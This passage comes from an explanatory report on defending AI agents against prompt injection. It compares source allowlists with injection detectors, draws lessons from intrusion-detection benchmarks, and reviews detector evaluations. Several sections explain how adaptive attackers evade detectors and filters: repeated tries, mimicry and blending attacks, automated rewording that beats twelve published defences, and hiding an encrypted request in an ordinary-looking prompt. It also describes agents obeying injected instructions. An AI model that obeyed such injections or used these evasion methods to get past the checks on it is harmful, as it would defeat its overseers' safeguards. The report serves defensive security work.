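Many of the exceptions would be easy to exploit. Of those based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would have applied to any program with the right file name, even if the attacker had no special privileges. One rule watches for a system library that both backup software and ransomware use. It ignores everything in the Program Files folder, an exception that had not changed in three and a half years. According to a comment in the rule, each organisation should replace this exception with ones for the particular programs it uses.

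These findings come from one public collection, where contributors respond to reports from many organisations. The researchers used a program to find exceptions. One person checked a sample of its results and confirmed about 83% of the additions it had detected. The study did not look for attacks that exploited the exceptions.

Allowlists probably grow similarly, because each entry is a standing exception to the rule that refuses everything, and an unnecessary entry bothers nobody. If the company added 24 suppliers a year to its list of 199 and removed entries at SigmaHQ's rate, the list would have nearly 300 entries after five years. If 20 suppliers a year had stopped doing business with the company, about 78 of those entries would be out of date and at risk of takeover.

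In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let it run certain commands without asking. According to Anthropic, that share was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad, such as one allowing any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. The figures don't show how long each person's list was or whether anyone removed old entries. They also cover only rules for actions, and no comparable figures exist for lists of content sources.

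Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules while it is running. A source list could similarly ignore an entry for a whole file-sharing site until someone narrowed it. Dhananjeyan and U recommend giving exceptions a review date and starting with those that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy, which made up 12.3% of the file exceptions they studied. An allowlist has the advantage that the program can record how many items each entry admits. An administrator can then remove suppliers that have sent nothing for a year, with little risk of refusing anything useful.

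## How detectors are tested and why scores fail to transfer

A company choosing a detector usually has to rely on somebody else's test. A detection rate of 95% applies only to the mix of attacks and harmless text used in that test, and the company's own inbox may resemble neither. Researchers learned this from network intrusion detectors. The largest public tests of those systems, in 1998 and 1999, contained errors that critics uncovered over the next decade. Several of the same errors affect tests of prompt-injection detectors.

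### The DARPA evaluations

In 1998, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran a large comparison of intrusion detectors, sponsored by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It repeated the comparison in 1999. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, explains that recordings of a real network would have raised security and privacy concerns, so the laboratory simulated an Air Force base instead. Software imitated hundreds of users who sent email, browsed the web and logged in to other computers, while the evaluators launched attacks and recorded the traffic.

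In 1999, eight research groups received three weeks of recordings to develop their intrusion detection systems. Two of those weeks contained no attacks, so that the groups could train anomaly detectors on them, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *1999 DARPA Intrusion Detection Evaluation Dataset*. The groups then ran their systems on two more weeks of recordings, which contained about 200 attacks of 58 types, and returned lists of alarms. An alarm counted as a detection if it named the right computer and came during the attack or within 60 seconds of it.

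At ten false alarms a day, the best system in each category of attack caught an average of 72% of known attacks but only 19% of new ones. All the systems missed ten of the attack types. Many systems relied on rules for known attacks, and these rules did not recognise new or altered versions. One anomaly detector that monitored system calls caught all 11 attempts by ordinary users to take full control of a computer running the Solaris operating system, but so did two rule-based systems.

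### Unvalidated harmless traffic

False alarms come from harmless activity, so a false-positive rate is only as realistic as the harmless data used to measure it. *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) pointed out that Lincoln Laboratory had published no evidence that detectors would behave similarly on simulated and real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of harmless rubbish, such as malformed packets from badly written software, but the published descriptions of the simulation did not mention any.

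The simulated base also had very little traffic. On four sample days, McHugh found averages of 9 to 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for a university building with around 100 workstations. This affected the results because the evaluators reported false alarms per day, which rise with traffic. A system that raised ten false alarms a day on the roughly 411 megabytes the base exchanged daily with the outside world would raise about 130 a day in the university building if it made errors at the same rate per megabyte.

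The mix of attacks was unrealistic too. The 1998 data contained 64 scans for weaknesses and 114 attempts by users to take full control of a computer, although scans were by far the most common hostile activity on real networks. An overall detection rate therefore depended heavily on which attacks the evaluators had chosen. Most of the 1998 test attacks targeted three computers, so a developer could have improved a system's score by ignoring the others, though McHugh did not accuse anyone of doing this.

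DARPA set a target false alarm rate of 0.1% but did not specify what was being counted. If one detector judges individual packets and another judges whole sessions, their rates are not comparable.

### A detector that read one byte

In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed how much the simulation could distort a score. They wrote an anomaly detector so simple that it "could not possibly work". It examined one byte of each packet that opened a connection to the base, recorded the values found in a week of harmless traffic, and then raised an alarm at any new value.

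The program checked only the third byte of the sender's four-byte internet address, yet it detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms in two weeks. The four best systems in the original evaluation had detected 40 to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with a limit of 100 false alarms.

The program had learned quirks of the simulated traffic. Harmless connections in the simulation came from only 29 outside addresses, so an unfamiliar address usually belonged to an attacker. On a real university server, Mahoney and Chan counted 24,924 addresses, more than half of which first appeared in the second half of the recordings. Each packet also carries a counter that drops by one at every router. This counter was one lower in many of the simulation's hostile packets, apparently because the evaluators had generated attacks and harmless traffic on different machines.

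When Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from the university server, the same one-byte program detected nothing. They also tested five more serious anomaly detectors, and the added traffic cut one of them, LERAD, from 87 detections to 30 at the same number of false alarms. Using somewhat subjective criteria, they judged that 56% of the original detections had a plausible cause, compared with 83% of those that remained. The exact numbers would differ elsewhere, because the real traffic came from a single server and contained a few attacks of its own.

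Wang and Stolfo tested PAYL on the 1999 recordings, and it detected 57 of 97 attacks. PAYL ignores addresses, but the content of the simulated traffic was also too regular. The simulated web requests named only five versions of a browser, while requests to the university server named 807 different programs. PAYL's results on Columbia University's traffic are therefore better evidence of how it would perform in use.

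### The KDD Cup data

Many researchers used KDD Cup 1999 instead of the recordings themselves. This collection summarises each connection in the 1998 data as 41 values. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, for example, tested negative selection on it. According to Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, in *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, the 41 values do not include the giveaways that Mahoney and Chan found. But the collection has other problems.

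About 80% of the connections in the dataset are attacks, so a program that labeled every connection an attack would be right about 80% of the time. Duplicates make up 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records. Two types of attack that flood a computer with traffic account for over 71% of the test data, and simpler tools can easily detect them. A detector could therefore score well while missing rarer, more harmful attacks.

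Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard learning methods three times each on samples of the training data. All 21 classifiers correctly labelled 98% of the full training data and 86.6% of the test data, which left little room for a new method to do better. Many researchers had also drawn both their training and test samples from the training data, where even very simple methods scored about 98%. Despite these high scores, few commercial products used anomaly detection, and Sommer and Paxson tried to explain this discrepancy a year later.

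The researchers released a corrected dataset, NSL-KDD, which removes duplicates and includes more of the records that classifiers found difficult. It still comes from the same simulated data, and the researchers chose its mix of easy and hard records rather than sampling it from real traffic.

Researchers kept using the data after these flaws were published. *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* (Engen, Vincent and Phalp) describes nearly a decade of use and conflicting results. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) notes that the 1999 recordings were still widely used despite their known artefacts. Researchers had few alternatives because organisations seldom release real traffic with its contents intact.

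### Fifteen detectors on tool outputs

Prompt-injection researchers also need harmless data with reliable labels. For the October 2026 study of fifteen detectors, Liu got this data from AgentDojo, which includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its 97 tasks. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack and recorded 339 outputs, all certain to be harmless.

Liu then planted an attack everywhere AgentDojo allows one, ran the same calls again, and labelled every output that had changed as injected. An earlier search for the attacks' exact text had labelled every output containing one type of attack as harmless, because AgentDojo splits long text across lines.

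The study used two other datasets, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and Liu added attacks to product names, which an outside seller might write. BIPIA is the collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions.

The table shows seven of the detectors. The first two columns of results use each detector's default threshold on AgentDojo's harmless outputs. For the other columns, Liu adjusted the threshold separately for each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of that benchmark's harmless items.

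| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
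| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. A company that chose it for its BIPIA score and then set its threshold to keep false alarms to 1% would miss about 98% of the AgentDojo attacks. ProtectAI v2, at its default threshold, would stop more than two thirds of the attack-free tasks, because each task reads three or four outputs on average and one flagged output is enough to stop it.

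Horizon-Labs did very well on both agent benchmarks. It flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 0.7% of τ-bench's. In a further AgentDojo test with different attack templates, it caught 87.9% of the attacks. Wolf Defender did almost as well. Poor results from older detectors therefore do not show that the whole approach fails.

These results are too imprecise to predict how many false alarms a busy assistant would produce. Even if the 339 outputs were independent, a detector that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate of up to about 0.9%. At the 0.7% measured on τ-bench, a detector checking 10,000 harmless items a day for an assistant would raise about 70 false alarms.

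The 1% thresholds are also uncertain. The 585 harmless outputs in the AgentDojo detection test are 195 outputs counted three times, once for each type of attack, so the threshold depends on the one or two harmless outputs with the highest scores. Liu's 95% interval for one language model used as a detector ran from 27 to 75%. PIGuard's ran only from 0 to 4.4%, so uncertainty in the threshold doesn't explain its low score on AgentDojo.

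### Which scores transfer

Liu used Kendall's τ to compare how benchmarks rank detectors. This measure is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For false-positive rates, τ was 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so both ranked roughly five out of six pairs of detectors in the same order.

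False-positive rates on ordinary prose, however, were a poor guide to those on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of harmless tool outputs from τ-bench. Tool outputs are often records full of field names and punctuation, which can cause false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate in the detection test fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

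A company can measure false positives on its own tool outputs without inventing attacks. It could run several detectors over last month's outputs, have someone check what they flag, and count the tasks each detector would have stopped. A detector's detection rate is much harder to estimate, because that requires realistic attacks the company has not yet seen.

### Training data that resemble the test

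PIGuard's high BIPIA score comes from training on complete BIPIA inputs. Its developers did not train it on the attacks in BIPIA's test half, and Liu's main results use only those attacks. Also including the attacks from the training half raised PIGuard's detection rate only from 95.1% to 97.9%, because both halves came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of email, table and code.

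Another overlap let Liu separate the effect of an attack's wording from the effect of the text around it. PIGuard's training data include 53 of the 62 attacks planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of tool outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one it had not. Only nine attacks were missing from the training data, so the small difference means little, but training on the wording clearly gave PIGuard no large advantage.

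Horizon-Labs seems to succeed because it was trained on input similar to the benchmarks'. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the five agent-related sources of its training data, but those sources do contain injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu's search could find only exact copies, and the developers of most of the other detectors have not published enough data for Liu to check. Wolf Defender's developers, for example, report results on a benchmark built from AgentDojo's attacks but have not released their training data.

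Even Horizon-Labs missed most of the BIPIA attacks that tell the model to do an unrelated task rather than misuse a tool. PIGuard caught 93% of these attacks, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 39%, and no other detector caught more than 20%. AgentDojo scores don't measure this weakness because all of AgentDojo's attacks tell the model to take an action.

### Harmless text that resembles attacks

PIDS-Bench, which Shire and Kim published in September 2026, focuses on harmless prompts about subjects such as security and system prompts. They trained three detectors and tested four existing ones. On ordinary test prompts, their best detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, of 0.988 out of 1. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of the 872 security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of the 600 written for the benchmark.

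Some of these errors occur because harmless prompts contain security vocabulary. A set of keyword rules caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts. A request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking scored 0.85 out of 1 on one of the trained detectors, which weighs individual words and pairs of words.

Shire and Kim tried to reduce their best detector's false positives by adding 419 harmless security-related examples to its training data. The false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on prompts written for the benchmark but stayed at 31% on prompts from public collections. A developer who tested only on the benchmark's own prompts would have missed the remaining errors. The new examples helped with similar harmless text, much as training on BIPIA helped PIGuard with BIPIA's attacks.

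Changing the threshold did not solve the problem either. None of the three trained detectors could keep its F1 score at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts from public collections. Many of those prompts scored far above any useful threshold.

Shire and Kim also calculated that the best detector's precision is 0.893 if 1 prompt in 10 is an attack and 0.070 if 1 in 1,000 is. Both figures are consistent with the detector's low error rate on ordinary prompts.

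Two detectors appear in both studies, and their ranking reverses. ProtectAI v2 caught 85.8% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench's ordinary test, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.9%. On AgentDojo, with false positives held to 1%, ProtectAI v2 caught 0.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%. The thresholds differed, but a company that read only one of the studies could easily choose the detector that did worse in the other. Scores for monitors of finished sessions also transfer poorly. One that Abbasi and colleagues tested was about six times as precise on AgentDojo as on their simulated sessions.

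### Old errors in the new tests

The newer studies correct some of the errors in the DARPA and KDD data:

| Error | DARPA and KDD | Liu | Shire and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial harmless data | Simulated users on an imaginary base | Reliable labels, but simulated tools | Some prompts from real conversations, but no real tool outputs |
| Training data too close to the test | Samples often from the same KDD file | Audit of two detectors for exact copies | All variants of a prompt kept on one side of the split |
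| Unrealistic share of attacks | About 80% of KDD records | Detection rates at 1% false positives | Precision at several attack rates |
| Attackers who do not adapt | Fixed attacks, some redesigned between rounds | Fixed attacks | Fixed attacks |

Neither study fully solves the problem of artificial data. In PIDS-Bench's main collection, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every harmless prompt, while public datasets supplied about half of the attacks. A detector might therefore score well partly by recognising GPT-4o-mini's style, just as the one-byte program recognised the simulation. AgentDojo's tidy records are also much simpler than many real web pages and long documents.

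An unrealistic share of attacks in the test data is the easiest error to fix, because anyone can recalculate a study's precision for a different base rate. Liu's 1% limit is still lenient for an assistant that rarely receives an attack, but there is too little data to test a much stricter limit, such as 1 in 100,000.

The 1999 DARPA evaluators went further than either new study by altering some of the 1998 attacks to evade the types of system that had taken part in the first round. For example, they left at least a minute between packets in some scans, and systems whose rules looked for rapid scans missed those scans. Attackers can make similar changes to injections, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds. The false-positive rates do not depend on what an attacker does.

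### How to test an allowlist

An allowlist has no detection rate comparable to a classifier's, because the tester determines the score by choosing where the attacks come from. A correctly working list blocks every attack from an unlisted source and admits every attack from a listed one. It is more informative to measure how many real tasks the agent can complete with the list in place and to check who can write to the listed sources.

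A company could measure the first by replaying past tasks with the list switched on, much as Liu replayed AgentDojo's tool calls. Suppose it replays 1,000 tasks, the list refuses at least one item in 120 of them, and 30 of those end with a wrong or missing answer as a result. The list has then spoiled 3% of the tasks.

The company should compile the list from records that end in May, then test it on June's tasks. If the list already included every source used in June, all of June's tasks would succeed, but the result wouldn't show how well the list would work in July. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert had this problem when they tested a store of normal connections on those same connections. The tester should also report results for new suppliers and research tasks separately, since combining them with routine requests could hide a high failure rate.

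The second measurement can also be adapted from Liu's method. The company would put a harmless marker, such as a random word, everywhere an outsider can write, including customer reviews, web forms and product names. It would then replay the tasks and count the admitted outputs that contain a marker. In Liu's figures, for example, planting text in every available place changed 144 of AgentDojo's 339 outputs, or 42%. An allowlist that approved all of AgentDojo's tools would have admitted all 144. The benchmark's designers chose those places, so the percentage is a poor guide to what a real company would find.

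Unlike a detection rate, this result does not depend on how an attack is worded, but it does depend on the company knowing every place where outsiders can write. Employees might easily forget a form such as the one in the ForcedLeak attack. The company could also ask someone without inside access to get a marker into the agent's context through any listed source, and record the easiest route they find. A route that needs only a free account is a much more serious weakness than one that requires a supplier's password. The tester should also try lookalike addresses, redirects and forged sender names to check that the program matches entries correctly.

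The two measurements have to be read together, because a list that admits nothing has no exposure to outsiders and one that admits everything never spoils a task. An administrator could record both for each entry, along with the date of the last check. Removing a file-sharing site that no task has used would disrupt nothing. The decision is harder for a shop whose pages are essential to many tasks but contain strangers' reviews, because removing it would stop those tasks and keeping it would let an attacker reach the agent through a review.

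## Attackers who adapt to the screen

Liu tested detectors against fixed attacks, as did Shire and Kim. But a fraudster targeting the company's invoice assistant can find out which detector the company uses and rewrite the email until it passes. Security researchers call someone who does this an adaptive attacker.

The case against relying on a detector rests on four premises:

- Many different wordings have the same effect on the agent.
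- The detector scores some of those wordings as normal.
- The attacker can search for one of them.
- One success is enough.

Attackers can choose from many ordinary wordings, and some hostile messages, such as the polite request about a new auditor, look normal without any search for a wording that passes. Whether the attacker can search, and whether one success is enough, depends more on the circumstances. Willison, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because a single successful attack can leak a user's private data. That is fair for secrets, since a leak can't be undone, but too harsh for losses that happen one at a time, since a company would much rather pay one fraudulent invoice than a hundred.

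### Repeated tries

As with false alarms in a long document, the probability of at least one success in *k* independent tries, each with probability *q*, is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

An attacker with a 1% chance per try has a 10% chance of success after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Real tries are seldom independent. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against a tool that adapts its injections. The last column applies the formula to the rate for a single try:

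| Tries | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted by the formula |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | – |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured rate probably rises more slowly because nearly every attack fails in some situations, while in others attacks succeed within a few tries. If each try had a 10% chance of success in half of all situations and no chance in the rest, the average success rate would be 5% after one try and could never exceed 50%, however many tries the attacker made.

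Newer models are harder to attack successfully. In the more recent test that Anthropic commissioned, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against its latest models without auto mode. At that rate, an attacker would need about 770 independent tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

The company may also notice the attacker and shut them out. If each try has probability *c* of leading to this, an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are shut out will succeed with probability *q*/(*q* + *c*). If *q* is 1%, and the company acts on every alarm from a detector that flags 90% of the tries, the attacker has about a 1% chance. If staff act on only 1 alarm in 50, because nearly all alarms are false, the chance rises to 36%. Blocking one email address achieves little if the attacker can open another.

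None of this limits an attacker who has a copy of the detector. Many of the detectors Liu tested are free to download, so an attacker can try any number of wordings in private. But the copy shows only whether a text passes the detector, and the attacker still has to get the agent to obey the text.

### Mimicry of system calls

Adaptive attacks on anomaly detectors long predate those on language models. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied how an attacker could use mimicry to evade pH, a successor to the system-call monitor built by Forrest and colleagues. They assume the attacker knows how pH works and can estimate its record of normal activity from similar computers.

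System calls give such an attacker a lot of freedom. Almost any call has a form that does nothing, so the attacker can use it as padding. The monitor also ignores the details of each call, such as which file a program opens.

Wagner and Soto treated evasion as a search for a call sequence that the monitor accepts and that still carries out the attack, with any amount of padding. A program could check in less than a second whether such a sequence exists.

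pH detected the first attack they examined in its original form. The sets did not overlap for that attack, because normal activity never included three of the calls the attack needed. They replaced those steps with others that would do similar harm, and within a few hours they had a sequence with no mismatches. Only eight of its more than 100 calls did any of the attacker's work.

They did not run the finished attack on a protected computer, and they tested only one attack, one target program and one monitor. They thought this showed that the risk exists but not how large it is. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002), in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*, independently reached a similar result by a different method. They identified a detector's weaknesses and altered common attacks to exploit them. For example, a monitor that compares six calls at a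 time cannot detect an irregularity that appears only across seven.

Someone attacking an AI agent can't compute *M*, because nobody can list all the wordings a language model will obey. The attacker has to find them by trial and error.

### Blending into network traffic

*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) demonstrates a similar attack on PAYL, the detector that scores how often each byte value occurs. The attacker controls a computer that normally communicates with the target, and knows how PAYL works but not its threshold. The attacker observes normal traffic, then re-encodes and pads the hostile code until its byte frequencies are close to those of that traffic.

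PAYL learned its profiles from 14 days of web traffic, which contained more than four million packets. The attacker needed only 8 to 14 packets of a given length to make a usable estimate of the simplest profile. A thief who broke into a supplier's mailbox would have a similar advantage, because the old invoices there are examples of normal email.

Making PAYL more sensitive didn't stop the attack. With PAYL set to flag 0.1% of harmless packets, the attack got through in a single packet of 1,460 bytes. At 10%, the attacker had to spread it over three packets. A detector that flagged 10% of the company's harmless items would refuse about 1,000 of them a day. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes was only slightly better, because normal traffic also scored higher on it, so the threshold had to rise.

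Fogla and Lee later showed in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* that finding the closest possible match to a normal profile is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This gives defenders little protection, because an attacker only needs a match close enough to stay below the detection threshold, and efficient methods can find near-optimal ones.

PAYL uses only simple statistics. Fogla and colleagues thought that detectors that analyse the structure and meaning of traffic might still catch the blended attacks, though they would need more computation. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is checking whether an action fits the user's task.

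### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed texts, scored them and used the scores to propose better ones. In one version, a language model wrote the variations. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition.

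The table shows results for some of the defences against prompt injection:

| Defence | Method | Automated attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---:|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detect hostile text | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 71% |
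| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The success rate against MELON rose to 95% when the attacker knew its design. PIGuard's relatively good result may be partly due to over-flagging, since it also flagged nearly 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs in Liu's test.

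Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine part of the user's task, and a detector could catch them only by flagging many more harmless texts. Combining detectors did not solve the problem. Two checks with independent errors do well against a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker looks for a text that passes both.

An ordinary fraudster would find evading the detector harder than the researchers did. Their search program received the detector's score after every attempt and used a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. They also attacked models from 2025 or earlier. However, automated search succeeded in only 69% of a selected set of tests, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

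The detectors Nasr and colleagues describe learned from examples of attacks as well as normal text. Pure anomaly detectors learn only from normal data, so the attacks on pH and PAYL are more relevant evidence about them.

### An adaptive test of fixed rules

None of the twelve defences was an allowlist. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which is closer to one because it permits only tool calls that fit a written policy. Ordinary code enforces the policy, but a language model writes it and may widen it after reading tool results. The adaptive attack tried to persuade that model to permit a harmful action.

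| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its milder wording made the agent less likely to follow it. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The researchers used a single hand-written attack and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight tasks in each of three settings. In one setting, no attack succeeded even without Progent. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security products on this kind of defence.

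A better reason to expect fixed rules to hold up is that code that checks a tool call against a rule can't be persuaded, so an attacker has to cause harm through permitted actions or get the rule changed. The same reasoning applies to a source list or a typed field, as long as no language model can add entries after reading outside text.

### Limits on filtering in theory

Nasr and colleagues showed that particular detectors fail. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) make the more general claim that for some models no efficient filter can recognise every harmful prompt.

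Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *r* is a random number and *t* sets the difficulty. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can shortcut the calculation by first reducing the exponent 2^*t* to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Everyone else has to square *r* *t* times in a row, and cryptographers believe that extra computers cannot speed this up.

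In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker replaces those random choices with the puzzle and the encrypted request, so the resulting prompt reads like an ordinary one. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle from the prompt, solve it, decrypt the request and carry it out, but a filter with much less time cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

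The result depends on four assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- Time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved.
- Harmless prompts vary enough to conceal a message.
- The model is built to look for such puzzles and obey what it finds.

Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may seem contrived, but they argue that an outside filter should work for any model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. The theorem does not show that filters must fail for the models companies use now.

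The final version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds small experiments with jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety filter, let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreaks in plain text, and 66 to 88% when the researchers put them into simple codes. Coded text looks strange, so an anomaly detector might well flag it, whereas the prompts in the proof look ordinary. The researchers conclude that a filter needs computing resources comparable to the model's. Companies that run a small model over each tool output, as Anthropic suggests, are therefore in the position the theorem describes, at least in terms of speed.

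An allowlist can avoid the problem by removing the variety that hides the message. The three invoice fields described earlier carry at most 34 bits, far too few to hold a puzzle and an encrypted request. A source list does not examine the wording, so the theorem does not apply to it.

### The attacker's task under default-deny

Rewording does not get past a source list, so the attacker has to go through a listed source and will need only the easiest one, even if the list also includes 199 well-protected suppliers. Stealing a supplier's password may be hard, but posting a review on a listed shopping site may take only a few minutes, much less work than finding a wording that beats a detector.

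A long allowlist gives an attacker more chances to succeed, just as repeated tries do. If each of the 199 suppliers had a 0.5% chance of losing control of its mailbox in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.995^199, or about 63%.

Attackers can practice evading a detector more easily than they can practice breaking into a supplier's email account. They may be able to download the detector and test wordings on it, whereas the account's owner may notice an intruder and warn customers. Once an attacker has broken in, however, the detector is the better defense. The allowlist admits everything the attacker sends from the account until someone suspends the supplier, while the detector checks each new message and may catch a careless one.

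With typed fields, the attacker doesn't need to capture a source, but gains only what the agent will do with false values.

Default-deny is clearly harder to evade than a detector when outsiders cannot write to any listed source, or when the fields are narrow and the agent checks their values against protected records. An allowlist that includes public comment pages may be easier to evade than a good detector.

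### Retraining, secrecy and variety

Developers can retrain a detector on attacks that got past it, but Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed collection of attacks gave almost no protection against new ones. Research on image recognition suggests that training helps when developers keep generating stronger attacks as they train, but only against the kinds of attack they generate. Retraining at least prevents a fraudster from reusing one successful email indefinitely, since each update may force them to find another that works.

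Another defence is to give each organisation a different detector. Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed a secret key that changes how each installation models normal traffic, so that an attacker who knows the general method still cannot imitate the right profile. Fogla and colleagues suggested a version of PAYL that counts pairs of bytes a random distance apart, but reported only preliminary results. An attacker would have to guess the distance, or several distances if the detector combined several models.

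Secrecy works less well if the attacker can see the detector's decisions. MELON relies on a hidden prompt, yet the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about that prompt. If the company's mail system sent a notice for every refused email, an attacker could learn from the notices which wordings pass. Refusing emails silently would deny the attacker this information, but honest suppliers would not know that their invoices had not arrived.

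Using a variety of models can also increase false positives. If the company used five models with independent errors and refused anything that any of them flagged, a 1% false-positive rate for each model would become 4.9% overall.

### Attackers who do not adapt

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks. Suppose 95% of the attacks on the company are copies of known ones and 5% are adapted to its detector. If the detector catches 90% of the copies and 10% of the adapted attacks, it stops 86% of all attacks.

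That share may fall as more companies adopt the same detector, because unskilled attackers copy the work of skilled ones. Wagner and Soto picked their attack script more or less at random, and it already included steps for escaping a common security restriction. The same steps appeared in many scripts for unrelated attacks. If adapted attacks grew from 5% to 50% of the company's total, the detector would stop only half of all attacks.

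## Using allowlists and detectors together

A company that uses both an allowlist and a detector can stop attacks that would get past one of them alone. A fraudster who finds wording that passes the detector still has to send it from an address the assistant accepts, and one who takes over a supplier's mailbox still has to write something the detector passes. The number of attacks the company stops depends on how it connects the two screens and on whether they tend to miss the same attacks.

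### Ways to connect them

The strictest arrangement admits an item only if its source is on the allowlist and the detector does not flag it. The order of the two checks does not affect which items are admitted, but checking the allowlist first uses less computing, because looking up an address takes almost none and leaves the detector fewer items to process.

A list also makes the detector's alarms less reliable, because it removes most attacks but leaves most harmless items for the detector to check. Suppose the list covers 9,000 of the company's 10,000 daily items and a fifth of attacks come through listed sources. At the web's base rate, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items would raise about 6,250 false alarms for each attack it catches, compared with nearly 1,400 without the list. The two checks together also refuse more useful items than either would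 alone, since an item has to pass both.

To reduce false alarms, a company might instead exempt listed sources from scanning, so that an item has to pass only one screen. This would cut false alarms from 100 a day to 10, but every attack from a hijacked supplier would get in. On the same assumptions, the assistant would admit about eight attacks a year, compared with three if the detector checked everything.

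The company can also have the program pass only listed items to the agent, hold the rest, and use the detector only to decide which held items a clerk sees. An attack that evades the detector then reaches only the clerk, who can check whether the sender is a real business without judging the wording. However, an injection detector would flag only about 10 of the 1,000 held items, so it would hardly shorten the clerk's queue, and a filter that recognises advertising would help more.

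Typed extraction lets in information from unlisted senders without their wording. The allowlist then determines how an item enters the agent's context, not whether it does. The agent receives the full text from a listed supplier, but only a category ("first invoice"), an amount and a date from the new supplier's Portuguese invoice.

### Labelled admission

Some tasks need a stranger's full text. The program can admit it with a label that reduces what the agent may do afterwards.

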